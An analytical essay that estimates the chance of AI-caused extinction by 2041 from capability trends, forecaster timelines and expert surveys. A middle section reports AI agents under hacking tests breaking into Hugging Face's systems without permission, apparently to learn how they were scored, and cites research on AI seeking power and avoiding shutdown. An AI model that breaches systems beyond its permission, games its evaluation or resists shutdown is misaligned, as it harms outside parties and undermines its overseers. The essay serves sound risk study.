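The probability of extinction by a given date depends on when dangerous AI arrives as well as on what it would do. If superintelligence is the only serious threat, a 60% probability of extinction within fifteen years requires high estimates for both. Someone who gives superintelligence an 85% chance of arriving in that period must also give about a 71% chance that extinction follows before the period ends. Someone who gives its arrival only a 60% chance must consider extinction certain to follow in time.

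The earlier superintelligence is built, the higher the probability of extinction by 2041, because the system would have more time to cause it and people would have less time to learn how to control the system. A superintelligence built in 2028 would have thirteen years before that deadline, while one built in 2040 would have one. Forecasters have therefore put much of their effort into estimating when superintelligence might be built, mainly by measuring how fast AI is improving and extending the trend. To judge whether extinction would follow, they rely on arguments like Carlsmith's and, increasingly, on how existing systems behave.

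### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Forecasters use METR's trend more than any other. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark and criticises how heavily people rely on the trend.

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete, where an agent is a system that takes actions on a computer instead of only answering questions. The length of a task is the time a skilled human needs for it. The agent itself is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays specialists to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs each AI on every task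 six times and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. That rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of between ninety minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

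METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months, which is slightly more than tripling each year. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the current rate at about tenfold a year. Its author expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* put the doubling time at four months.

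Forecast dates depend heavily on whether the horizon doubles every seven months or every four. Going from a horizon of 16 hours to a working year, or about 2,000 hours, takes seven doublings. That would take two years and four months at the faster rate and about four years at the slower one. Nobody knows what horizon, if any, would correspond to superintelligence, so neither figure gives a date for it.

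METR's doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But a constant error of that size is 1.2 doublings, so at the recent rate it would move every date by about five months. An error in the growth rate matters far more to a fifteen-year forecast.

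A more basic difficulty is that equal multiples of task length may not be equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI ability has this problem, because no unit of AI progress represents a fixed amount in the way a degree Celsius does. A straight line on a chart of horizons therefore shows that horizons are growing steadily, but ability could be growing faster or slower.

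METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and have results that a program can check. Until November 2026 METR regarded any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable because it had too few long tasks. That month *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reported that the models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

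Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar division. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can use the results to train models. AI research involves a lot of programming, but people also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and AI may improve more slowly at that.

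### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project forecasts a series of milestones on the way to superintelligence. The earliest is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would prefer a research staff of only AIs to one of the best human researchers working without AI. The milestone after that is AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The project's computer model simulates how each stage of automation speeds up the research that leads to the next.

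The model originally used METR's horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive. In late summer 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its forecasters trust coding uplift most. They assume that the gain from AI, meaning the uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that the automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to what surveys of Anthropic's employees implied, the same growth would take 15 months.

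The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. METR's study of engineers measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may be inclined to exaggerate, reported an average of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgment between these figures.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is only modest support, since the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that their existing views might have biased their choices, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing. Some also doubted that the probabilities from their model should be so high. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly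 90% to 80%, partly to allow for problems nobody had thought of.

Writing scenarios gives the project another way to estimate dates. When Kokotajlo began work on *AI 2027*, the story's timing was close to his median forecast, his co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Lifland accepted that vaguer stories are more likely to be true but thought a specific one was worth working through. The team can later compare the story with events and adjust its dates. If progress runs at 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028.

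All these forecasts are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible.

### The revisions of November 2026

Kokotajlo's dates have moved both later and earlier. By the end of 2025 his median for the automated coder was late 2029, well after the date in *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. A much larger change came in November, after four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

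METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's estimate that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which METR called very uncertain. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and wasn't confident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

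Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of any of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

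Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The team also filtered the futures its existing model had simulated, keeping only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, which was how the team interpreted METR's result. In half of these, the superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large. With a result that surprising, the model may be wrong in ways that also affect its later dates, and METR's estimate may be too high. The team had several ideas about what had gone wrong but no firm conclusion.

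Other people who already feared AI takeover also became more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. It noted that most of the AI safety community still expected such extreme risks to be a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would lose control of its future that year.

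These reactions shouldn't count as many separate pieces of evidence, since most were responses to the same partly secret report. Someone who already gave superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2041 also has little room to raise that probability. The report could raise her forecast of extinction mainly if she concluded from it that people will have less time to prepare.

### Evidence that progress is slower in practice

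AI progress looks less dramatic in real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concluded that humans were still central to its research.

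In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate agents' 80% horizon, the length of task on which they succeed 80% of the time. He got 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were more than thirty times as long, and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than a hundred times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection had implied.

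The size of the gap matters less than how fast it changes. A hundredfold difference is fewer than seven doublings, so if real-world horizons doubled every four months, they would reach any given level a little over two years later than the benchmark did. That delay would hardly affect a forecast for 2041, but slower growth would affect it much more. Starting from 16 minutes, an 80% horizon of one working year is about thirteen doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in 2039 if it doubled every year, or in 2046 if it doubled every eighteen months.

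The cause of the acceleration at Anthropic is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. If they're right, progress could slow when spending does, whereas progress driven by AI improving AI research could keep accelerating.

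If AI developed slowly enough, the sixty-percent forecast could not be right, however dangerous AI turned out to be. For example, the median member of an expert panel might give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, expect it in 2050.

If AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The chance by 2041 must be lower. On these estimates, the probability of extinction through AGI by 2041 could not be 60%, even if AGI killed everyone on the day it arrived. For instance, if the chance of AGI by 2041 were 30%, and extinction followed by that year in 71% of those cases, the probability would be about 21%.

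The 40% is only approximate, because it combines medians that may belong to different people. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 60%, 80% and 95% that AGI arrives this century and, in the same order, probabilities of 80%, 30% and 50% that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives this century. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 48%, 24% and 47.5% for AGI by 2050, with a median of 47.5%. A panel's median also doesn't show which members expect AGI within a few years, and those members could consistently hold a very high forecast.

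Under a strict definition of AGI, which requires matching skilled humans in every occupation, extinction could come before AGI. An AI could become able to do all AI research, or to overpower humanity, while still falling short of skilled humans in an occupation such as law or teaching.

### From dates to seventy percent

Forecasts of AI progress don't show whether superintelligence would kill everyone. On *The Daily Show*, Kokotajlo put the chance of "all humans dead or something similarly bad" at 70%. Asked to clarify, he said "extinction", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. He also guessed "something like five years", which could refer to the arrival of superintelligence or to the catastrophe. His answer is more specific than his earlier 70–80% for "doom", but "something similarly bad" leaves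 it unclear how much of the 70% is for everyone dying.

Kokotajlo's reasons include the unsolved alignment problem, the race between companies, and people's growing dependence on AI. He argues that governments and businesses are building AI into infrastructure and armed forces, which will make it hard to switch off, and that millions of superintelligent systems could eventually run their own industry without people. These reasons support a high probability, but not 70% in particular. If he gives a 90% chance of superintelligence within fifteen years and his 70% covers the same period, he must think that superintelligence, if it arrives in that time, has about a 78% chance of leading to extinction or something like it.

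War games are one way he and his colleagues have explored what would happen next. In *The OpenAI Whistleblower*, a personal newsletter, gcoleman86 describes players taking the parts of the White House, Beijing, the AI companies and the AI itself, while the organisers watch how often the game ends in disaster. Such games can reveal mistakes that a lone author would miss, such as a government learning too late what a company has built. But the proportion of games that end badly is not an estimate of the real probability, because the organisers decide how capable the AI is and what goals it has, and those are the facts in dispute. A game in which the AI secretly seeks power and can outwit everyone will usually end badly, however well the players perform.

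Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster makes people take his 70% more seriously. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of AI progress, and the newsletter notes that The New York Times later found a number of its predictions accurate. He and Lifland also graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July more data had raised the figure to about 75%, and the AI Futures Project later gave a range of 70–90%.

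It is a good record on a difficult subject, with some clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings the country's AI projects together in 2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The team's largest error was about how prominent AI would become in a public opinion survey. The grades also depend on the authors' own choices, such as which measures to include and how to average them.

All these results are about the speed of AI development and how companies, governments and the public respond. They support Kokotajlo's dates much more than his belief that superintelligence would kill everyone, which no forecaster could have tested against past cases. His record might persuade a reader to raise her probability that superintelligence arrives by 2041 from 60% to 90%. If she thinks extinction would follow in 20% of cases, her overall probability of extinction rises only from 12% to 18%.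 To accept anything like his 70%, she would also have to accept his views about alignment and control. The newsletter presents his accurate predictions as a reason to believe the 70% without making this distinction.

### Learning from experiments and incidents

Observations of AI behaviour can bear on whether superintelligence would be dangerous before anybody builds it. How far an observation should change a forecast depends on how much more likely it was if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for updating on evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

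new odds = old odds × P(evidence | catastrophe) / P(evidence | no catastrophe)

The vertical bar means "assuming". A forecaster who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If she observes something three times likelier when catastrophe is coming, her odds become 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. To reach 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, she would need evidence 13.5 times likelier when catastrophe is coming. That is a demanding standard, because an event with a 95% chance of happening if catastrophe is coming would need to have only a 7% chance otherwise.

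Forecasters could apply the rule to several events in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without permission. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at working out how the test was scored. The Los Angeles Times reported a sharp rise that year in incidents in which people lost control of AI. It also mentioned research in which AI systems tended to seek power, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

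To worried observers, the July incident looks like an early version of what the arguments for catastrophe predict. To pursue a narrow objective, hundreds of agents acted together against an outside company, although nobody had asked them to. The developer's precautions failed on systems far weaker than a superintelligence. David Krueger, quoted in the same newspaper, concluded that people should stop AI development now instead of waiting for further signs of its growing abilities.

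A sceptic can accept all those facts and be much less alarmed. The agents were taking a hacking test, so it is unsurprising that their mistakes involved hacking, and doing well on a test is very different from wanting to rule the world. People discovered the attack and responded to it. OpenAI temporarily stopped training a powerful model, and its researchers' work on safety and alignment grew faster after the incident. AI optimists told the Los Angeles Times that most predicted disasters, from nuclear power to the Y2K computer bug, did not happen because people fixed problems as they appeared. They also argued that AI would still need humans to build and control things in the physical world.

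Under Bayes' rule, the two interpretations differ in how likely such incidents would be without a coming catastrophe. The worried observer might think that incidents like this had a 90% chance of occurring by now if catastrophe is coming and a 30% chance otherwise, which raises a 10% forecast to 25%. The sceptic might think careless testing of capable agents would produce accidents in almost any world and put the chances at 90% and 80%, which raises 10% only to 11%. An optimist who thinks visible failures are more common in worlds that learn from them in time might choose 60% and 80%, which lowers 10% to under 8%.

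The sceptic seems right that the July incident is weak evidence that AI will cause human extinction. It is strong evidence that agents can break important limits while pursuing an objective, and that a leading company can fail to prevent this. But it doesn't test whether AI could defeat a determined response by the whole of humanity, or whether it would kill everyone if it did. Someone who already expected AI to break rules, and whose doubts are about what would happen afterwards, has little reason to change her forecast.

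Researchers often put models in unusual situations to see whether they could behave badly, and failures attract more attention than uneventful tests. With thousands of people searching, somebody was likely to find alarming behaviour whether or not catastrophe is coming. It would be more informative to know how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, and whether it increases or decreases as models become more capable.

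Treating related incidents as independent can also inflate an estimate. Suppose five incidents each seem three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Multiplying all five factors would raise a 10% estimate to 96%. But incidents at the same few companies, involving models trained in similar ways, probably share causes. Once the first has happened, the others are likely whether or not catastrophe is coming, so the correct estimate after all five might be little more than the 25% justified by the first alone.

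## What surveys of AI researchers report

The high forecasts described so far come from a few people, most of whom work on the dangers of AI, but surveys show how common such views are among AI researchers in general. The largest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The typical respondent in recent rounds gave AI a 5% or 10% chance of killing or permanently disempowering humanity, usually with no deadline. A substantial minority gave much higher figures.

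### The 2023 survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, they emailed researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. They also offered $50, because a pilot group that was offered money had replied more often.

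Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. All three concerned the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version named humans' inability to control AI as the cause, and another limited the period to 100 years.

| What respondents had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
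|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

Depending on the version, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave 10% or more.

No version of the question specifies a fifteen-year period, and all of them combine extinction with disempowerment, so none of these figures is a forecast of extinction by 2041. But if respondents were consistent, the hundred-year version implies that their average for extinction alone within fifteen years was at most 14.4%, and it may have been far lower. If the annual risk were constant over the century, a 14.4% risk would come to 2.3% in fifteen years, and the median of 5% would come to 0.8%.

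Because the mean answer was 14.4%, no more than 24% of respondents could have answered 60% or higher, even if everyone else had answered zero. The real share was probably much smaller. On a related question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, only about one respondent in ten gave a probability of at least 25% to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

The answers to the three versions are not fully consistent. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI cannot be more likely than one caused by AI in any way. Yet the version that mentions loss of control produced the higher mean, 19.4% against 16.2%. Different people answered the two versions, but the gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

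The deadline made surprisingly little difference. Either most researchers who fear a catastrophe expect it within a century, or many of them paid little attention to the deadline. If the second explanation is right, a question about fifteen years might also have produced a mean close to 14%, and treating that as a considered fifteen-year forecast would have been a mistake.

Another survey used a short deadline, but for much smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if business continued as usual. The examples of a catastrophic result were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, and a million deaths would be about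 one in 8,000 people alive today. A reader could easily mistake a fair summary of those ratings, such as "a 10% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030", for a forecast of extinction.

### Why the mean is three times the median

On the main version of the 2023 question, the mean was about three times the median because some respondents gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.4%, almost the same as in the survey. The 80% answer accounts for nearly half of the mean. If it had been 40%, the mean would have been 12.4% and the median would still have been 5%.

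The real answers must have been distributed similarly. Half the respondents gave 5% or less, so they contributed at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half must have averaged at least 27%.

The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean is the right estimate for someone who knows nothing about the question and thinks each respondent equally likely to have the right probability. But few people should trust every respondent equally. Someone who answers 50% to mean "I have no idea" raises the mean by as much as someone who concluded 50% after years of study.

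Reporters mostly quoted the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described the January 2024 headlines as all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That claim leaves out disempowerment and makes 5% sound like an agreed estimate, though at least a quarter of respondents to the main version of the question gave 19% or more.

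About 68% of the researchers thought human-level AI was more likely to be good for humanity than bad, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. SMARTmania reported that the mean probability given for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 18% and the median was 10%. That question received 1,489 answers, and about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey.

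If the question was worded as in the main version of the 2023 survey, the median had doubled since then, but opinion may have changed much less. At least 41% of respondents had already given 10% or more in 2023. If only another 9% of respondents had raised their answers from 5% to 10%, the median would have doubled while the mean rose by less than half a percentage point. The mean actually rose by about two points, some of which could reflect differences in who replied. The answers are also older than the publication date suggests. The researchers gave them a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

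In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents put the probability at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more, in some cases as high as 100%. Hanania concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which leaves a non-expert with no consensus to rely on. The researchers do disagree about the number, but a non-expert can still learn something from their answers. About three quarters gave at least 1%, which is a high probability for an outcome this bad, and about three quarters gave no more than 25%. Someone who believes the probability is 60%, or zero, therefore disagrees with most of the researchers.

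A reader of Hanania's post pointed out that some of the low forecasts probably assume governments will ban or restrict the technology, which would make them a poor argument against regulation.

Language models give much the same answer as the median researcher of 2024. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question and averaged five answers from each. Kauk warns that the results are not independent judgments, because the models probably reflect their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. Treating a chatbot's estimate as a second opinion on the survey may therefore count the same researchers twice.

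Researchers' views about the pace of development may have changed more than their probabilities of extinction. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The questions were different, so the figures don't measure the change exactly. Researchers could also support a slowdown without giving extinction a high probability, because a 5% chance could be reason enough.

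### Two views of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind this disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study.

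Participants first rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field did not ask for a probability of extinction, so the results concern attitudes to the danger and cannot directly explain why one researcher says 5% and another 60%.

The answers fell into two groups. Respondents who see AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. This division closely resembles the dispute over Carlsmith's premises, because a system with no goals would have no reason to seek power.

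Many people held a mixture of the two views. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two answers are consistent, since these people may have thought the risk serious but smaller than the strongest warnings suggest.

Participants who were less familiar with AI safety tended to be less worried about catastrophic risks. Of all participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew the term better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation of −0.23), but familiarity with the term accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion.

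Some of the differences look larger. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), only 15% thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only 23% of the sample, about 26 people, knew the term well, so that 15% is about four people.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The correlation between familiarity and concern cannot establish this, because people who are already worried are also more likely to look for the arguments. Safety researchers alone could produce much of the correlation, since they have to know the terms for their work, and people who doubt the danger seldom choose that career. On the averages Field reports, being a safety researcher correlates at about −0.4 with believing that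 people overstate the risks, which is stronger than the correlation for knowing about instrumental convergence.

Even if learning the arguments makes people worried, the arguments could still be wrong. People who know the vocabulary of astrology, for example, probably believe in it more than others do. A person can also know an idea without knowing its name. 51% of Field's participants agreed that drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AI, but far fewer knew the term for the theory that predicts them.

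Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in their much larger sample. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. They also note that concern may be what leads people to think about the subject. Another comparison in the same paper is more striking but hard to believe. In it, 71% of those who had thought most about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, but a separate table gives a median of 5% for what appears to be the same group. If it is the same group, the figures contradict each other, because the median would have to be above 10%.

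Field also included a small experiment, which can separate cause from effect better than a correlation can. Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

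### An audience at Harvard

A longer presentation had a clearer effect on a very different group. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a public talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about thirteen minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for thirty-five minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

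Kestin and Soares adapted the main AI Impacts question but told people to assume that companies would develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The mean answer was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% afterwards. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept theirs the same.

The 50.5% figure mostly reflects who attended. People who go to a talk with that title are likely to be interested in the danger already, and only half of them completed both surveys. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The assumption that nobody would restrain the companies probably raised the estimates too. Most of the audience were not AI researchers. About half worked outside academia, and only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers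 of any kind.

Self-selection is less of a problem for the change in estimates, because Kestin and Soares compared each person's answer with their earlier one. The fifteen people who had heard only a little about the arguments changed most, raising their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points, and none of them lowered theirs. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by an average of 3 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

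This suggests more strongly than Field's correlation that hearing the arguments can make people more worried, but the study has weaknesses. It had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to, although their answers were anonymous. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The change of 6 points is also small compared with the 34-point difference between this audience before the talk and the researchers surveyed in 2023.

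Before the event, attendees' familiarity with the arguments was not significantly related to their estimates, unlike in the surveys of researchers. Self-selection could explain this, because people who were neither familiar with the subject nor worried about it had little reason to attend.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

The researchers in 2023 could type any number, but the Harvard audience had to choose one of seven ranges. Only two of the ranges were below 20%, and the middle range was labeled "roughly a coin flip". Many people take the middle of a scale to be the normal answer, so these options may have encouraged higher estimates. The ranges also exaggerated the change in the median, which moved from 40–60% to 60–80% while the mean rose by only 6 points.

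An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, showed how powerful such effects can be. College graduates estimated existential risks from AI, and some saw example odds of other unlikely events alongside the question. Those who saw the examples gave much lower estimates, by a factor of almost a million according to Grace and colleagues. That is roughly the difference between 5% and one in 20 million.

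A likely reason is that most people have never worked out a probability for human extinction. They may feel only that it is unlikely but not absurd, so the form of the question affects the number they give. When asked for a percentage, they may think a small whole number such as 1% or 5% is suitably low. After seeing that ordinary accidents can have odds of one in many thousands or millions, the same people may think 5% is far too high. Neither answer is necessarily more accurate, since percentages could push estimates too high and the examples could push them too low.

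AI researchers are more used to numbers, and Grace and colleagues thought this might weaken the effect without removing it. They also argued that example odds were unlikely to lower the researchers' answers radically, because those who had thought most about the danger gave higher numbers. This argument is somewhat reassuring about respondents with settled views, but many had thought about the subject only a little, and their answers could depend heavily on how the question was asked.

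Their own survey contains a smaller example. Nearly everyone answered both one version of the extinction question and the question about the long-run effects of human-level AI. For the latter, they assumed that somebody would build it and divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the main extinction question. The lower figure is surprising, because assuming that such AI arrives should, if anything, raise the probability of disaster. People may have given the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign probabilities to four others.

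Questions about dates produced similar contradictions. Researchers who named the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of arriving chose a date 17 years away on average. For those who instead gave the probability that it would arrive by fixed years, the 50% point was 34 years away.

Every surveyed percentage therefore depends partly on how the survey asked for it, but the effect is probably greatest for low numbers. Someone who goes from 5% to one in a million may feel she is only saying "unlikely" more carefully, whereas someone who goes from 60% to one in a million has changed her mind about whether the event will happen. Suppose that, in the earlier example of ten people, everyone who had answered 5% or less switched to almost zero after seeing the odds of rare events, and nobody else changed their answer. The median would fall from 5% to almost zero only because the question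 changed. The mean would fall only from 16.4% to 15%, because it comes mostly from the four most worried people. How far to trust it would depend mainly on whether those four were right.

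## Forecasting tournaments and the problem of scoring

Forecasting tournaments, unlike surveys, score participants' probabilities once the outcomes are known. This gives participants a reason to think hard and lets others see who was accurate. Researchers first identified superforecasters, like those who rated Carlsmith's premises, in the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament run in the early 2010s by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the project's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts.

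Those contests had many questions, most of which were resolved within a year or two. Whether humans go extinct within fifteen years is a single question that could take fifteen years to resolve.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Nobody can judge this from one forecast. If she says 70% and the event doesn't happen, she may be badly calibrated, or it may be one of the three in ten that she expected not to happen.

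The Brier score turns a forecasting record into a number. Each forecast receives the score

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

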